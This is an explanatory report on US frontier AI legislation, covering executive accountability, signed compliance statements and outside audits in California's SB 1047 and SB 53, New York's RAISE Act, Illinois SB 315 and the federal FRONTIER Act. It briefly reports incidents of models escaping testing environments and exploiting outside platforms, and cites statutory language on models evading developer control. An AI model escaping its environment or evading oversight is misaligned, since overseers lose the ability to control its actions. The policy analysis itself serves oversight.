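# Senior-Executive Accountability and Audits for Frontier AI Developers in US State and Federal Proposals

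## What these laws require, and of whom

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the largest general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. Since 2024, legislators in several US states and in Congress have proposed requiring these companies to write, publish and follow a plan to keep their models from causing a catastrophe. Many of the proposals also make a senior executive personally responsible. Depending on the proposal, the executive must ensure that the company follows its plan, sign a statement that it did, or risk a fine or prison if it did not. Several would have outside auditors check whether the company followed the plan and, in some versions, whether the executive in charge had real authority.

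California passed the country's first such law, SB 53, in 2025, according to the law firm Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). New York and Illinois followed, but Congress has enacted nothing comparable. The law firm DWT's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says the three state laws share the "same core regulatory template", so California's definitions can be used for most of the field.

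### Which models and which companies

SB 53 defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces the statutory text, which defines a foundation model as one with broad training data, general output and a wide range of possible tasks. The operation count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning by the developer. Ten thousand chips, each performing 10^15 operations a second, would need to run continuously for about 116 days to reach the threshold.

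The figure comes from President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023, which remains the reference point for most state bills, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of American and international rules. CSIS reports that in May 2026 the research group Epoch AI tracked three models above the threshold (Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5) and around fifteen between 10^25 and 10^26.

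Computing power is only a stand-in for danger, but it is a practical one because a company knows how much it plans to buy before it starts, whereas it learns what the model can do only later. SB 53 directs California's Department of Technology to review the definitions every year and to consider, among other things, whether a company can tell in advance that the law covers it, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. Computing power does tolerably well on the first two criteria but less well on the third, since outsiders such as Epoch AI have to work from estimates.

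The main objection to regulating only the largest and most expensive models is that smaller, specialized ones might turn out to be equally dangerous. Governor Gavin Newsom raised it in 2024 when he vetoed SB 1047, California's earlier and stricter bill, writing that such a law "could give the public a false sense of security". The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 later gave the objection some support because it reportedly cost only $6 million, although CSIS notes that the total cost of the work behind it seems to have been much higher. When California's legislators passed SB 53, they acknowledged in its findings that smaller developers may need a separate law in future. In *RTFB*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) interprets AB 1, a California bill of December 2026, as lowering the compute threshold to 10^25.

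Revenue and spending thresholds keep the heavier duties away from companies that could not easily bear them, which the findings in SB 53 describe as "avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". SB 53 defines a large frontier developer as one whose revenue, together with that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the preceding calendar year. Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a model and must report critical safety incidents, but only a large one must write a safety framework.

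A revenue test can miss a laboratory that spends billions of its investors' money on training before it sells much. The federal bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), closes most of this gap by pairing a low revenue threshold with a high spending threshold. It defines a large developer as one with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years. For a "very large" developer, the thresholds are $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending. AB 1 sets its threshold at $100 million a year in spending on frontier research and development, according to *ASSURE Act* (2026), a summary from the office of Bauer-Kahan, the bill's author.

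### What a safety framework contains

The safety framework is the developer's written plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk. (SB 1047 and the early drafts of New York's law called much the same document a "safety and security protocol.") SB 53 defines "catastrophic risk" narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or evading the control of its developer or user. The definition does not cover a chatbot giving one patient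 bad medical advice, however serious the result.

SB 53 requires the plan to cover ten topics. A large developer must describe the capability thresholds at which it would treat a model as potentially catastrophic, how it assesses models against them, and what safeguards it then applies. It must explain how it reviews those assessments before releasing a model or using it extensively in-house, how it uses outside assessors, and how it protects unreleased models from theft. The plan must also cover the developer's response to safety incidents and the risks of using its models internally, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. Finally, the developer must describe how it uses recognized standards, how it updates the plan, and its "internal governance practices to ensure implementation".

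SB 53 leaves nearly all the specifics to the company and prescribes no particular threshold or test. It makes the company's own promises binding, since a large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish the framework. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) explains that frontier companies hold much of the technical expertise, so the law leaves them to design their own practices and disclose the evidence, and gives public bodies the means to verify their claims. Whether this works depends a good deal on whether someone inside the company can make it keep those promises when that is expensive. SB 53's only item on internal governance does not require the company to put a named person in charge.

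### Designation, certification and personal liability

Suppose a developer's framework promises that, before each release, specialists will test whether the new model can help an amateur make a biological weapon. The testers fall behind schedule, and the company releases the model without the test. Under SB 53, California can seek a civil penalty from the company of up to $1 million per violation, according to FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, which compares the state laws with a federal draft. But there may be no one person inside the company who is responsible for the lapse, because the testers were waiting for access and the product team assumed that they had finished.

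Designation means that the company must make a senior person responsible for ensuring that it follows the framework. If the company skips a required test, the board or an investigator can ask that person why she let the launch go ahead. Any fine still falls on the company, and designation achieves little if she lacks the power to delay a release. The FRONTIER Act would therefore have an outside auditor assess the "designation and empowerment of senior personnel" responsible for ensuring that the developer, its employees and its contractors carry out the framework.

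Certification adds a signed statement from a named officer that the company complied, much as chief executives sign for financial reports under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. An officer who is about to sign has a strong reason to find out whether every promised test took place. If she finds that one did not, she must disclose it or refuse to sign, because otherwise she would be signing a false statement. SB 53 has a weaker rule, which forbids a large developer to make materially false or misleading statements about its compliance, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. The company, rather than an officer, is responsible for violations.

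Personal liability means that a court can fine or imprison the officer herself. How much this would change in the example depends on how much fault the statute requires. A strict version would reach her even if nobody had told her about the missing test, while a narrower one would reach her only if she knew of it or ordered the launch anyway. The FRONTIER Act's penalties for breaching the framework duties, up to $1 million per violation per day, fall on the developer. Its criminal provision instead covers willful violations of emergency orders, which the Secretary of Commerce could use to suspend work on a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk (Trahan's office, *Section-by-Section Summary*, 2026).

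A legislature can adopt any one of these measures without the others. Requiring a developer to name a responsible executive is a much smaller step than threatening that executive with prison, and the prison penalty needs a separate argument.

### Four kinds of checking

People in this debate use the words "audit" and "evaluation" loosely. A model evaluation tests what a model can do and whether its safeguards hold. The biological weapons test that the company skipped in the earlier case is an example. Either the company's own staff or outsiders can run an evaluation.

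Internal audit is a function within the company, independent of the teams it checks, that reports to the board on whether the company's controls work. An internal auditor would look for a record of the weapons test, find none, and ask how the model had passed the launch procedure. She would not normally run the test herself.

In a compliance audit, an outside auditor similarly checks whether the developer followed its own framework, so a competent one should catch the skipped test. The lawyers Levi, Ridgway and colleagues report in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) that Illinois was the first state to require such an audit every year. The requirement begins on January 1, 2028, according to the Illinois Senate GOP's *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026).

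If the framework instead requires only that staff fill in a short questionnaire about weapons risks, and they do, a compliance audit would find no violation. Finding fault would take an adequacy assessment, an outside review of whether the framework and its safeguards are good enough. The FRONTIER Act would require this of very large developers, in addition to the compliance audit, and would assign the work to federally licensed independent verification organizations (IVOs). The IVOs would judge whether a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and magnitude of each. That is much harder to judge than whether a test took place. But compliance audits alone give a cautious company a reason to promise little, unless regulators also set a minimum for what the framework must contain.

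Even careful sources conflate testing a model with auditing a company's conduct. CSIS describes third-party evaluation as independent experts testing a model, but its examples include the Illinois audit, which examines the company's conduct. The terms for those who do the checking can also mislead. California enacted its own certification scheme for independent verification organizations in September 2026, according to the Governor of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), so the term is no longer purely federal. AB 1 proposes embedded evaluators, whom the state would assign to work inside large developers.

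### Why the start of training matters

Two of the dangers a law might address, theft and internal use, can arise before a model is released to the public. Anyone who steals a model's weights, the numerical parameters adjusted in training, can run the model without the developer's monitoring. A developer can also use a model for its own programming and research well before offering it to customers. SB 53 defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, so a duty that begins at deployment does not cover a model that the company has so far used only internally.

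SB 53 defines a frontier developer as someone who has trained, "or initiated the training of", a frontier model, and counts the computing power the developer intends to use as well as what it has used. A company can therefore come under the law while its first frontier model is still in training. The framework has to cover unreleased weights and internal use, although the transparency report on a particular model is not due until deployment.

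Events in 2026 made the earlier stages look more urgent. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) refers to dozens of incidents in which models escaped testing environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms. Bauer-Kahan's office said it is unclear whether any of the past year's incidents met SB 53's threshold for a mandatory report. The doubt arises because the law counts loss of control over a model, or theft of its weights, as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. California's November 2026 recommendations call for independent testing both during and after training.

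On the first day of training, a law can usefully require a developer to state how it will guard the weights, how it would halt the run and who is in charge, but not to report what the model can do, because the developer does not yet know. Duties at that stage must therefore concern the organization more than the model, which is one reason that proposals to regulate training tend to require a responsible executive.

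### The cases by date

The state laws may not last in their present form. The FRONTIER Act includes preemption, meaning federal law would displace state law, and Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois statutes as its targets. The bill grew out of a broader discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Obernolte's office. Neither is close to enactment. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists the FRONTIER Act's referral to committee in July as the last action, and the sponsors of the broader draft have never formally introduced it, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026). Bills still pending when a new Congress begins on January 3, 2027, will lapse.

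| Measure | Year | Status in December 2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | 2024 | Governor Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 | CSIS |
| California SB 53 | 2025 | Law since September 29, 2025; in effect since January 1, 2026 | Goodwin |
| New York RAISE Act | 2025 | Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025; amended by S.8828 | CSIS; DWT |
| Great American AI Act (federal) | 2026 | Discussion draft, not introduced | Newsweek |
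| Illinois SB 315 | 2026 | Governor JB Pritzker signed it on July 6, 2026; takes effect January 1, 2027 | Levi and colleagues |
| FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925 (federal) | 2026 | Introduced July 23, 2026; in House committee | LegiScan |
| California law on certifying IVOs | 2026 | Governor Newsom signed it in September 2026 | Governor of California |
| California AB 1 (ASSURE Act) | 2026 | Introduced December 7, 2026 | Bauer-Kahan's office |

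## California's SB 1047 (2024): senior personnel, contractors and duties before training

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, and many of the provisions in later state and federal bills have a precedent in it. The final version, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), would have covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million of computing power to train, along with some expensive fine-tuned versions of them. It used the term "critical harm" where SB 53 later used "catastrophic risk". Critical harm included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and damage of at least $500 million from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. In June 2024, staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) estimated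 that the most advanced models at the time had used roughly a tenth of the computing threshold, so the bill was written for models that did not yet exist.

LegiScan's *Bill Texts* lists twelve versions of the bill. The Senate passed an early version in May by 32 votes to 1. According to Wikipedia's article on the act, the Assembly passed the final version on August 28 by 48 to 16, and the Senate agreed to it the next day by 30 to 9. Between the May and August votes, legislators rewrote the provisions on executives several times.

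### How the executive clause changed

By the California Legislature's April 8 draft, the bill contained two separate provisions about senior people. The first would have required the developer to send the state an annual certification of compliance "signed by the chief technology officer, or a more senior corporate officer". The recipient was the Frontier Model Division, a new office that the bill would have created within the Department of Technology. This requirement seems to date from the bill's introduction, since it is already in an early print from the Legislature.

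Second, the developer had to designate senior personnel to be responsible for ensuring that employees and contractors carried out the safety and security protocol, the bill's name for the safety framework. The same people would monitor and report on this work and conduct audits, "including through third parties as appropriate". The company could therefore decide whether to bring in an outside auditor.

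In the April 8 draft, perjury, the crime of knowingly swearing to something false, applied to a document in which a developer told the state before training that its model would lack dangerous abilities. The California Legislature's April 16 draft extended it to the annual certification, so a chief technology officer who signed the certification knowing that the company had broken the rules could face prosecution. The bill's other penalties were civil and fell mainly on companies.

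The California Legislature's June 5 and July 3 drafts kept the perjury wording. The June committee amendments would also have required the signing officer to describe how she had verified compliance, what materials she had reviewed and what testing supported her conclusion, and to give contact details for any outsiders she had relied on. The committee also changed the designated person's task from ensuring "implementation" of the protocol to ensuring "compliance" with it.

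The final bill replaced the certification with a "statement of compliance" and dropped the words "under penalty of perjury". An officer of the same rank still had to sign it. The statement went to the Attorney General because legislators had also cut the Frontier Model Division from the bill. LegiScan lists only two amended versions between July 3 and the final text, dated August 19 and August 22, so legislators removed the threat of a perjury prosecution in the last weeks before the vote.

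| Version | Officer's signed statement | Outside audit |
|---|---|---|
| April 8 | Annual certification to the Frontier Model Division | At the developer's discretion |
| June 5 | The same, under penalty of perjury | At the developer's discretion |
| June 18, committee text | The same, with an account of how the officer checked | From 2028, a certificate from an accredited auditor before use or release |
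| July 3 | The same, with the latest audit report | From 2028, an annual audit that also assesses the "designation and empowerment" of senior personnel |
| Final text | Annual statement to the Attorney General, without perjury | The same annual audit, from 2026 |

The bill still required a developer to submit a signed statement to the state, the first within 30 days of releasing the model or using it for anything other than training, evaluation or legal compliance. A developer that used an unreleased model for its own research would therefore have had to submit one. Further statements were due each year only while the model was in commercial or public use or available for it, so a model that never left the company might have needed just one.

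The officer had to assess in the statement what critical harms the model might cause and the risk that the protocol would fail to prevent them even if everyone followed it. Reporting that all the promised tests had taken place would not have met the second requirement. If the protocol required only a weapons questionnaire, an officer who thought the questionnaire useless would have had to tell the Attorney General so or sign an assessment she did not believe.

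SB 1047 set no penalty for the officer who signed a developer's compliance statement, so it is unclear what would have happened to an officer who signed despite having reason not to. The Attorney General could have sued over a violation of the act, but the duty to submit the statement belonged to the developer. The bill would also have barred developers from making false or materially misleading statements about their protocols where doing so broke another state law.

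### What the final bill required before training

The final bill put eight duties on a developer "before beginning to initially train" a covered model. In the order of the text, the developer had to:

1. Put in place reasonable cybersecurity protections, including physical and administrative ones, against theft, misuse and unsafe modification of the model. These had to suit the risks, including attacks by the most sophisticated adversaries.
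2. Build the capability to carry out a prompt "full shutdown", meaning a halt to the training run and to every copy and derivative of the model under the developer's control. In using it, the developer had to consider whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure.
3. Write and implement a separate safety and security protocol.
4. Ensure that staff and contractors implemented the protocol as written, including by designating senior personnel.
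5. Keep an unredacted copy of the protocol, with records and dates of every revision, for as long as the model was available for commercial or public use plus five years.
6. Review the protocol every year in light of the model's capabilities and industry practice, and change it if necessary.
7. Publish a redacted copy and send it to the Attorney General, who could ask to see the full one. After a material change, the developer had 30 days to publish and send an update.
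8. Take reasonable care to implement any other appropriate measures to prevent unreasonable risks of critical harm.

A company cannot complete an annual review or keep a record for five years before it starts training, so the bill is best read as requiring the arrangements to exist on the first day of training and continue afterwards. On that reading, the company had to have the designated person in post before the run began, when a delay would cause comparatively little disruption and nobody had yet promised customers a launch date.

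The third duty, the protocol, required the most work. It had to specify protections that would, if they succeeded, satisfy the developer's duty of reasonable care. It also had to set out a procedure for testing whether the model posed an unreasonable risk, and explain how the tests accounted for later modification and for the model's possible use in building another dangerous one. The protocol had to describe the conditions for a full shutdown and the procedure for amending the protocol itself. Finally, it had to state its requirements objectively and in enough detail for an outsider to "readily ascertain" whether the company had followed them. This last requirement made auditing possible, because an auditor cannot check compliance with a vague promise about safety.

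Before releasing the model or using it for anything beyond training and evaluation, the developer had to assess whether it could reasonably cause or materially enable a critical harm. The developer also had to record the tests and results in enough detail for outsiders to repeat the procedure, take reasonable care to put safeguards in place, and ensure as far as reasonably possible that the model's actions could be traced to the model. If an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained, the developer could not release the model or use it beyond training and evaluation.

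### An outside contractor

Suppose a developer is a month from starting a covered training run. It has hired a security company to operate the system that will store the weights during training, and a biology consultancy to design tests of whether the model could help someone make a weapon. The protocol allows eight named people to copy the weights. It also requires the consultancy to have its tests ready before the run starts and to repeat them at fixed points during training.

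The final bill required the developer to ensure that both firms followed these rules, and to put senior personnel in charge of "ensuring compliance by employees and contractors" and "monitoring and reporting on implementation". A signed contract would not have been enough. The designated executive would presumably have needed to get the protocol's terms into both contracts, see the storage system's access logs, and confirm that the consultancy had finished its tests before she let anyone declare the company ready. The bill does not list these steps, but it is hard to see how she could have monitored the two firms without something like them.

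If the security company gives a ninth engineer access to the weights because one of the eight is on leave, the executive might find this in the logs. She might also hear about it from someone at the security company, because the bill's whistleblower provisions covered contractors. The bill required the developer to let contractors' employees working on the model use its anonymous internal reporting channel, and to give anyone who used it monthly updates on the investigation. It also barred both the developer and the contractor from retaliating against an employee who took evidence of a violation to the Attorney General.

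If she wants to postpone the training run until she knows what the ninth engineer copied, and the head of research refuses, the bill gave her no authority to insist. It required the company to make her responsible but let it decide whether she could stop a run, see every system or hire anyone to help her.

SB 1047 required only that the designated person be "senior", which it did not define. A vice president might qualify, and so might the manager of a small compliance team. The annual statement, by contrast, had to be signed by the chief technology officer or someone more senior, and that officer could also be the designated person. "Personnel" could mean one person or a committee, and the company did not have to give the state a name. The designated person had to report on implementation, but the bill did not specify to whom. It also did not define "contractor" for this purpose, which would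 have mattered for a cloud provider whose machines hold the weights but whose staff never work on the model.

There is a case for the designation clause's flexibility, because frontier developers differ in structure and a title that carries real power at one may be ceremonial at another. Requiring a "chief safety officer" might only have led companies to give someone that title. But the flexibility also made it easier for a company to comply only on paper, and the clause by itself provided no way to distinguish this from real compliance.

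Finally, the bill set no personal penalty for the executive. If a thief had used the ninth engineer's account to take the weights, the Attorney General could have sought a civil penalty from the developer of up to 10 percent of the market cost of the computing power used in training, or up to 30 percent for a later violation. For a model that used $100 million of computing power, the maximum would have been $10 million for the first violation and $30 million for a later one. A court deciding whether the developer had taken reasonable care would have considered how faithfully the developer had followed its protocol, so the executive's monitoring records could have helped or hurt the company a good deal.

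The final bill allowed these penalties only for violations that caused death, bodily harm, property damage or theft, or that posed an imminent threat to public safety. The July 3 draft had no such limit on penalties but restricted court orders to those cases. The final bill removed that restriction. Under the final bill, a company whose failure to designate anyone caused no such harm or threat could therefore have faced an order to appoint someone, but probably not a fine.

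### The audit and the "empowerment" of senior personnel

Until June 2024, SB 1047 left outside audits optional. The Assembly privacy committee, chaired by Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who later wrote AB 1, then proposed making them compulsory from January 1, 2028. Under the committee's version, a developer would have needed a certificate of compliance from a state-accredited auditor before using or releasing a covered model, so an auditor could have blocked a release by refusing the certificate.

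The July 3 draft replaced this with an annual audit and a written report. The start date stayed the same, but the auditor lost the power to hold up a model, and the state would issue guidance on good auditing rather than accredit auditors. The final bill kept the annual audit but moved its start two years earlier, to January 1, 2026. It also dropped the perjury penalty, which had been the only criminal threat to an individual officer.

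The final bill required each developer of a covered model to retain an independent auditor every year, with no exception for a model that was still in training. The auditor would have access to the unredacted materials needed for the audit. The report had to include detailed assessments of the developer's steps to comply and its internal controls, any violations found, any recommendations for improvement, and the lead auditor's signature. The developer would publish a redacted copy, send that copy to the Attorney General, and give the Attorney General the full version on request. It could redact only what was reasonably necessary to protect public safety, trade secrets or legally confidential information.

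The bill mentioned the designated executive again in its passage on internal controls, which required the auditor to assess the "designation and empowerment of senior personnel" responsible for compliance by the developer, its staff and its contractors. The July 3 draft added the phrase, which was not in the committee's June text. Illinois's SB 315 and the federal FRONTIER Act later adopted it.

The audit clause covers the executive's "empowerment", which the designation clause does not mention. In the contractor example, an auditor could therefore interview the executive and the head of research, learn that one had overruled the other, and describe this in a report that the Attorney General could read. The auditor could also ask whether the executive had ever delayed anything, how many people worked for her, and whether she learned of decisions before or after her colleagues made them. The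 audit clause also covers compliance by the developer itself, while the designation clause mentions only employees and contractors. A chief executive's decision to skip a test is perhaps better described as the company's failure than as an employee's.

The bill set no standard for how much authority the responsible executive needed. An auditor could report that she had no power to stop a training run, and the company could answer that the law did not require her to have it. The main remedy was public disclosure of the finding, unless the company could justify redacting it. Public embarrassment may work fairly well on firms that need the trust of customers and their own researchers, but it is weaker than a legal requirement.

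SB 1047 required the auditor to examine compliance with the whole section of the act, including the duties of reasonable care and the ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk, and not just whether the developer had followed its own plan. If the protocol contained only the weapons questionnaire, a conscientious auditor would have had to ask whether it could satisfy those duties. The audit was therefore partly an assessment of the protocol's adequacy, although the bill did not describe it as one.

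This made the auditor's job harder, and so did the timetable. Audits would begin in January 2026, but the Government Operations Agency had until January 1, 2027 to issue binding rules for them, including rules on auditors' independence. A new nine-member Board of Frontier Models would have to approve those rules. In the first year, auditors might have had only "best practices for auditors" to follow, and few people had ever done such an audit. The bill forbade auditors to knowingly make a material misrepresentation and provided civil penalties for those who broke the audit rules intentionally or recklessly. An auditor could therefore be fined for misdescribing the designated executive's authority, although the executive faced no fine.

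### The objections and the amendments

The California Chamber of Commerce led the opposition on behalf of a coalition of trade associations. When the Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill in early April, CalChamber (2024) complained of "confusing and infeasible requirements" and argued that the federal government was already dealing with the issue. Its main example was the demand for a "positive safety determination" before training. The April 8 draft required every developer of a new covered model to determine beforehand whether it could reasonably exclude the possibility that the model would have a hazardous capability.

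The April 16 draft made this step optional and renamed it. A developer could claim a "limited duty exemption", which would release it from most of the other duties. CalChamber still objected, arguing in a letter quoted in the Assembly privacy committee's analysis that a developer has to train a model to test it, yet could not train it until it had determined that the model was safe. It called this a "perpetual catch-22" that would prevent companies from training frontier models altogether.

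The first half of this argument is strong, but the conclusion does not follow from the drafts. A developer that could not claim the exemption could still train its model if it first put the security measures, shutdown capability, protocol and designated personnel in place. A developer could also claim the exemption without testing the new model if it expected the model to perform worse on the relevant benchmarks than an existing one that plainly lacked hazardous capabilities, and to be no more capable in general. CalChamber would have had a stronger objection to another clause, which prohibited developers from starting training if an unreasonable risk remained that someone could use the model to cause a critical harm. Nobody could have been very sure before training whether such a risk remained.

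The committee's staff accepted the central point, calling it confusing to ask for such an assessment before a model has been trained, "that is, before it exists". The committee abolished the exemption and dropped the clause on refraining from training. CalChamber is unlikely to have wanted this result, because every developer of a covered model now owed the full set of duties. But a company could now perform the duties that applied before training, because it would set up its governance first and assess the model after training it.

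Later amendments went further in the same direction. Up to July, the protocol had to identify specific tests and results that would provide "reasonable assurance" that the model posed no unreasonable risk. The final bill instead required a testing procedure that took reasonable care to find out whether it did. This standard concerned the developer's conduct rather than how the model turned out, which a developer cannot know at the start. Reasonable care was also familiar in California law. A Senate Judiciary Committee analysis of the bill noted that the Civil Code already makes people responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care. The final bill also no longer required the protocol to include enough detail for outsiders to repeat the tests. That requirement applied instead to the records the developer would keep when it tested the finished model.

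On perjury, the coalition wrote that vague and possibly infeasible requirements would expose developers to "harsh penalties, including potential criminal liability". An executive who checked carefully but made an honest mistake would not have committed perjury. However, she would have had to swear that the company's safeguards were "reasonable", which is harder than swearing to a fact such as the date of a test, because competent people disagree about what is reasonable. After a disaster, a prosecutor might well suspect that she had known the safeguards were inadequate. The people best qualified to sign might also have been the most reluctant, because they would understand how much they did not know.

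The bill's defenders responded to the general complaint about burdens but largely left the objection about criminal liability unanswered. The committee's staff wrote that the requirements were "not onerous", applied only to models costing over $100 million to train, and resembled both published guidelines and procedures that the developers "already claim to implement". Encode Justice, one of the three sponsoring organizations, added that models of this size did not yet publicly exist. The June 5 draft had also tried to ease concerns by specifying that reasonable assurance did not mean full or practical certainty.

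These replies do not really address what an individual should have to swear to. A chief technology officer whose company claims to follow a procedure may still hesitate to risk prison over her judgment of whether the procedure is good enough. Legislators could have kept the perjury penalty for matters of fact, such as whether the promised tests took place and which documents the officer had read, and left the judgments to an unsworn statement. That would have met much of the objection and preserved most of her incentive to check compliance. Instead, they removed the penalty entirely but kept the requirement that she describe how she had verified compliance.

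The audit attracted less specific criticism, at least in the June record. CalChamber complained of high compliance costs and regulatory uncertainty, and the Chamber of Progress, another industry group, argued that the bill favored the largest existing developers over newcomers. But both were responding to a draft in which outside audits were still optional. The cost argument is also weaker against an audit that applies only to companies spending $100 million on a single training run. The stronger concern was whether anyone was qualified to do the audits. Under the committee's version, a shortage of accredited auditors could have held up every covered release in the state. Requiring an annual report without a veto removed that danger, though moving the start to 2026 left less time to find and train competent auditors.

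The committee's analysis opens with a letter that shows why supporters wanted outsiders involved. In it, current and former employees of frontier AI companies wrote that the companies have strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight, and that they did not believe "bespoke structures of corporate governance" would be enough to change this. A designated executive is such a structure unless someone outside the company examines what she can do. Mowshowitz similarly argued in his *Guide to SB 1047* that the bill mainly added transparency to existing law. Companies would have to publish and follow their protocols, explain their choices and submit to annual audits, and he hoped that being watched would make them do a better job.

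### The veto

Governor Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. The law firm Foley reports that he highlighted concerns about which models the bill covered. He warned that leaving out smaller models could create a false sense of security. In his veto message, he also criticized the bill for not considering whether a system was operating in a high-risk setting.

The second reason closely matches CalChamber's objection, in its June letter, that the bill "regulates AI technology as opposed to its high-risk applications". The first only partly resembles industry's criticism. Both rest on the view that training compute is a poor guide to danger, but if small models can be as dangerous as large ones, the natural remedy is to regulate more developers, which the trade associations were not asking for.

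Newsom vetoed the bill because he disliked its scope, not because of the duty to designate senior personnel, the signed statement to the Attorney General or the annual audit. Legislators had already removed the perjury penalty and the safety determination required before training, so the bill he vetoed contained neither. Supporters of the executive and audit provisions could reasonably propose them again in another bill.

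Overriding the veto would have required a two-thirds vote in each house. The Senate's 30 votes for the final bill were enough, but the Assembly's 48 were six short.

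## New York and California in 2025: laws passed without audits

Legislators in New York and California returned to frontier AI in 2025, the year after Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act initially included most of SB 1047's provisions on executives and auditors. California's SB 53 had no audit requirement at first, gained one in July and lost it by September. Both bills became law, and neither requires anyone outside a company to check whether the company follows its safety framework.

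### New York's original bill

An early text of New York's RAISE Act, print S. 6953-A, required a large developer to implement a written "safety and security protocol" before deploying a frontier model. The last of the protocol's seven requirements was to "designate senior personnel to be responsible for ensuring compliance".

SB 1047 had made designating a responsible person a separate duty and let the company keep the name private. New York's bill put the designation in the definition of the protocol, so a document that put nobody in charge would not have qualified. The developer would also have had to publish the protocol and send a copy to the state's Division of Homeland Security and Emergency Services. It could have redacted the name in these copies to protect an employee's privacy, but it would have had to show the Division or the Attorney General a nearly complete version on request.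 The state could therefore have learned who was responsible, or at least that person's job.

Under the bill, a company whose next training run would make it a large developer had to put a protocol in place before the run began. At that stage, it had to designate senior personnel but did not have to describe its tests. Companies that were already large developers had until deployment to do so. Deployment included using a model internally for anything except development, evaluation or legal compliance.

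The bill also copied SB 1047's annual audit, including the auditor's assessment of whether the responsible executives had real power. The first audits would have been due almost at once, because the duty began 90 days after the bill became law, or 90 days after a company qualified as a large developer if that came later. Auditors had to follow "best practices", but the bill created no body to accredit them and set no detailed rules on their independence, so a developer that wanted a lenient audit could probably have found someone to do it. But violations carried penalties of up to $10 million for the first and $30 million for later ones.

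The bill's whistleblower protections covered contractors, unpaid advisers and corporate officers as well as ordinary employees. If a company had overruled the executive in charge of the protocol on something she reasonably believed to be seriously dangerous, she could have told the Attorney General, and the company could not lawfully have punished her for it.

### California's "trust but verify"

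After the veto, Newsom convened the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models. In its final report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (June 2025), the group described its principles as "trust but verify", meaning that companies would disclose their safety practices and a third party would check that the disclosures were true.

"Transparency alone is insufficient", the working group wrote, in a passage quoted in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), a paper from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI). The working group gave the example of the tobacco industry, which misled the public about its products even though evidence of the harm was available.

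Senator Wiener expanded SB 53, which had dealt with whistleblower protections and a public computing cluster, to put this advice into law. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's hearing analysis, *SB 53* (July 2025), presents the bill as a response to an "evidence dilemma", in which legislators may entrench rules that do not work if they act early, but may act too late if they wait for proof. Requiring companies to publish their plans and test results is a reasonable response, since it produces evidence without committing the state to particular safeguards. Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025), in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*, call this "evidence-generating transparency". But the evidence is reliable only if companies produce it honestly and carefully, which is why the working group wanted verification too.

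### Audits from 2030, added in July and removed by September

The July 8, 2025, version of SB 53 had no audit requirement. The privacy committee, which had made audits compulsory in SB 1047 a year earlier, proposed one for its hearing on July 16. A third party would have audited each large developer annually to check whether it complied with its own safety protocol. This was narrower than the SB 1047 audit, which also covered the legal duty of reasonable care.

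The audits would have started in 2030, which the committee's staff said would "give time for the nascent industry of AI auditors to grow". There was a case for going more slowly than SB 1047, which would have started its audits in January 2026, before the state had to finish writing the rules for them. Still, four and a half years is a long time in this field. A fixed date in law could also have helped to create the missing auditors, because a firm is more likely to train staff for this work if it knows that several very rich companies will have to buy it.

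The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection approved the bill by 10 votes to 0, but by September 5 the bill no longer required audits. The committee's next analysis, *SB 53* (2025), prepared for a hearing on September 11, lists the removal of audits first among changes made "to address opposition concerns". The shortage of auditors had been a reason to delay audits until 2030. It did not justify dropping them altogether, and the analysis does not cite it as a reason for doing so.

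### Describing governance instead of designating an executive

SB 53 never included SB 1047's duty to designate senior personnel. The July 8 text listed nine subjects that a developer's protocol had to cover, such as testing, cybersecurity and the use of outside assessors, but none concerned who was in charge. By September the list had ten subjects, one of which requires a large developer to describe how it approaches "instituting internal governance practices to ensure implementation of these processes".

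Each company decides what to write. One developer might state that its chief risk officer reports to the board and can stop a training run or a release. Another might write that a committee of senior leaders regularly reviews safety matters. Both would seem to have addressed the subject, although the second description puts no individual in charge and gives the committee no stated power to stop anything.

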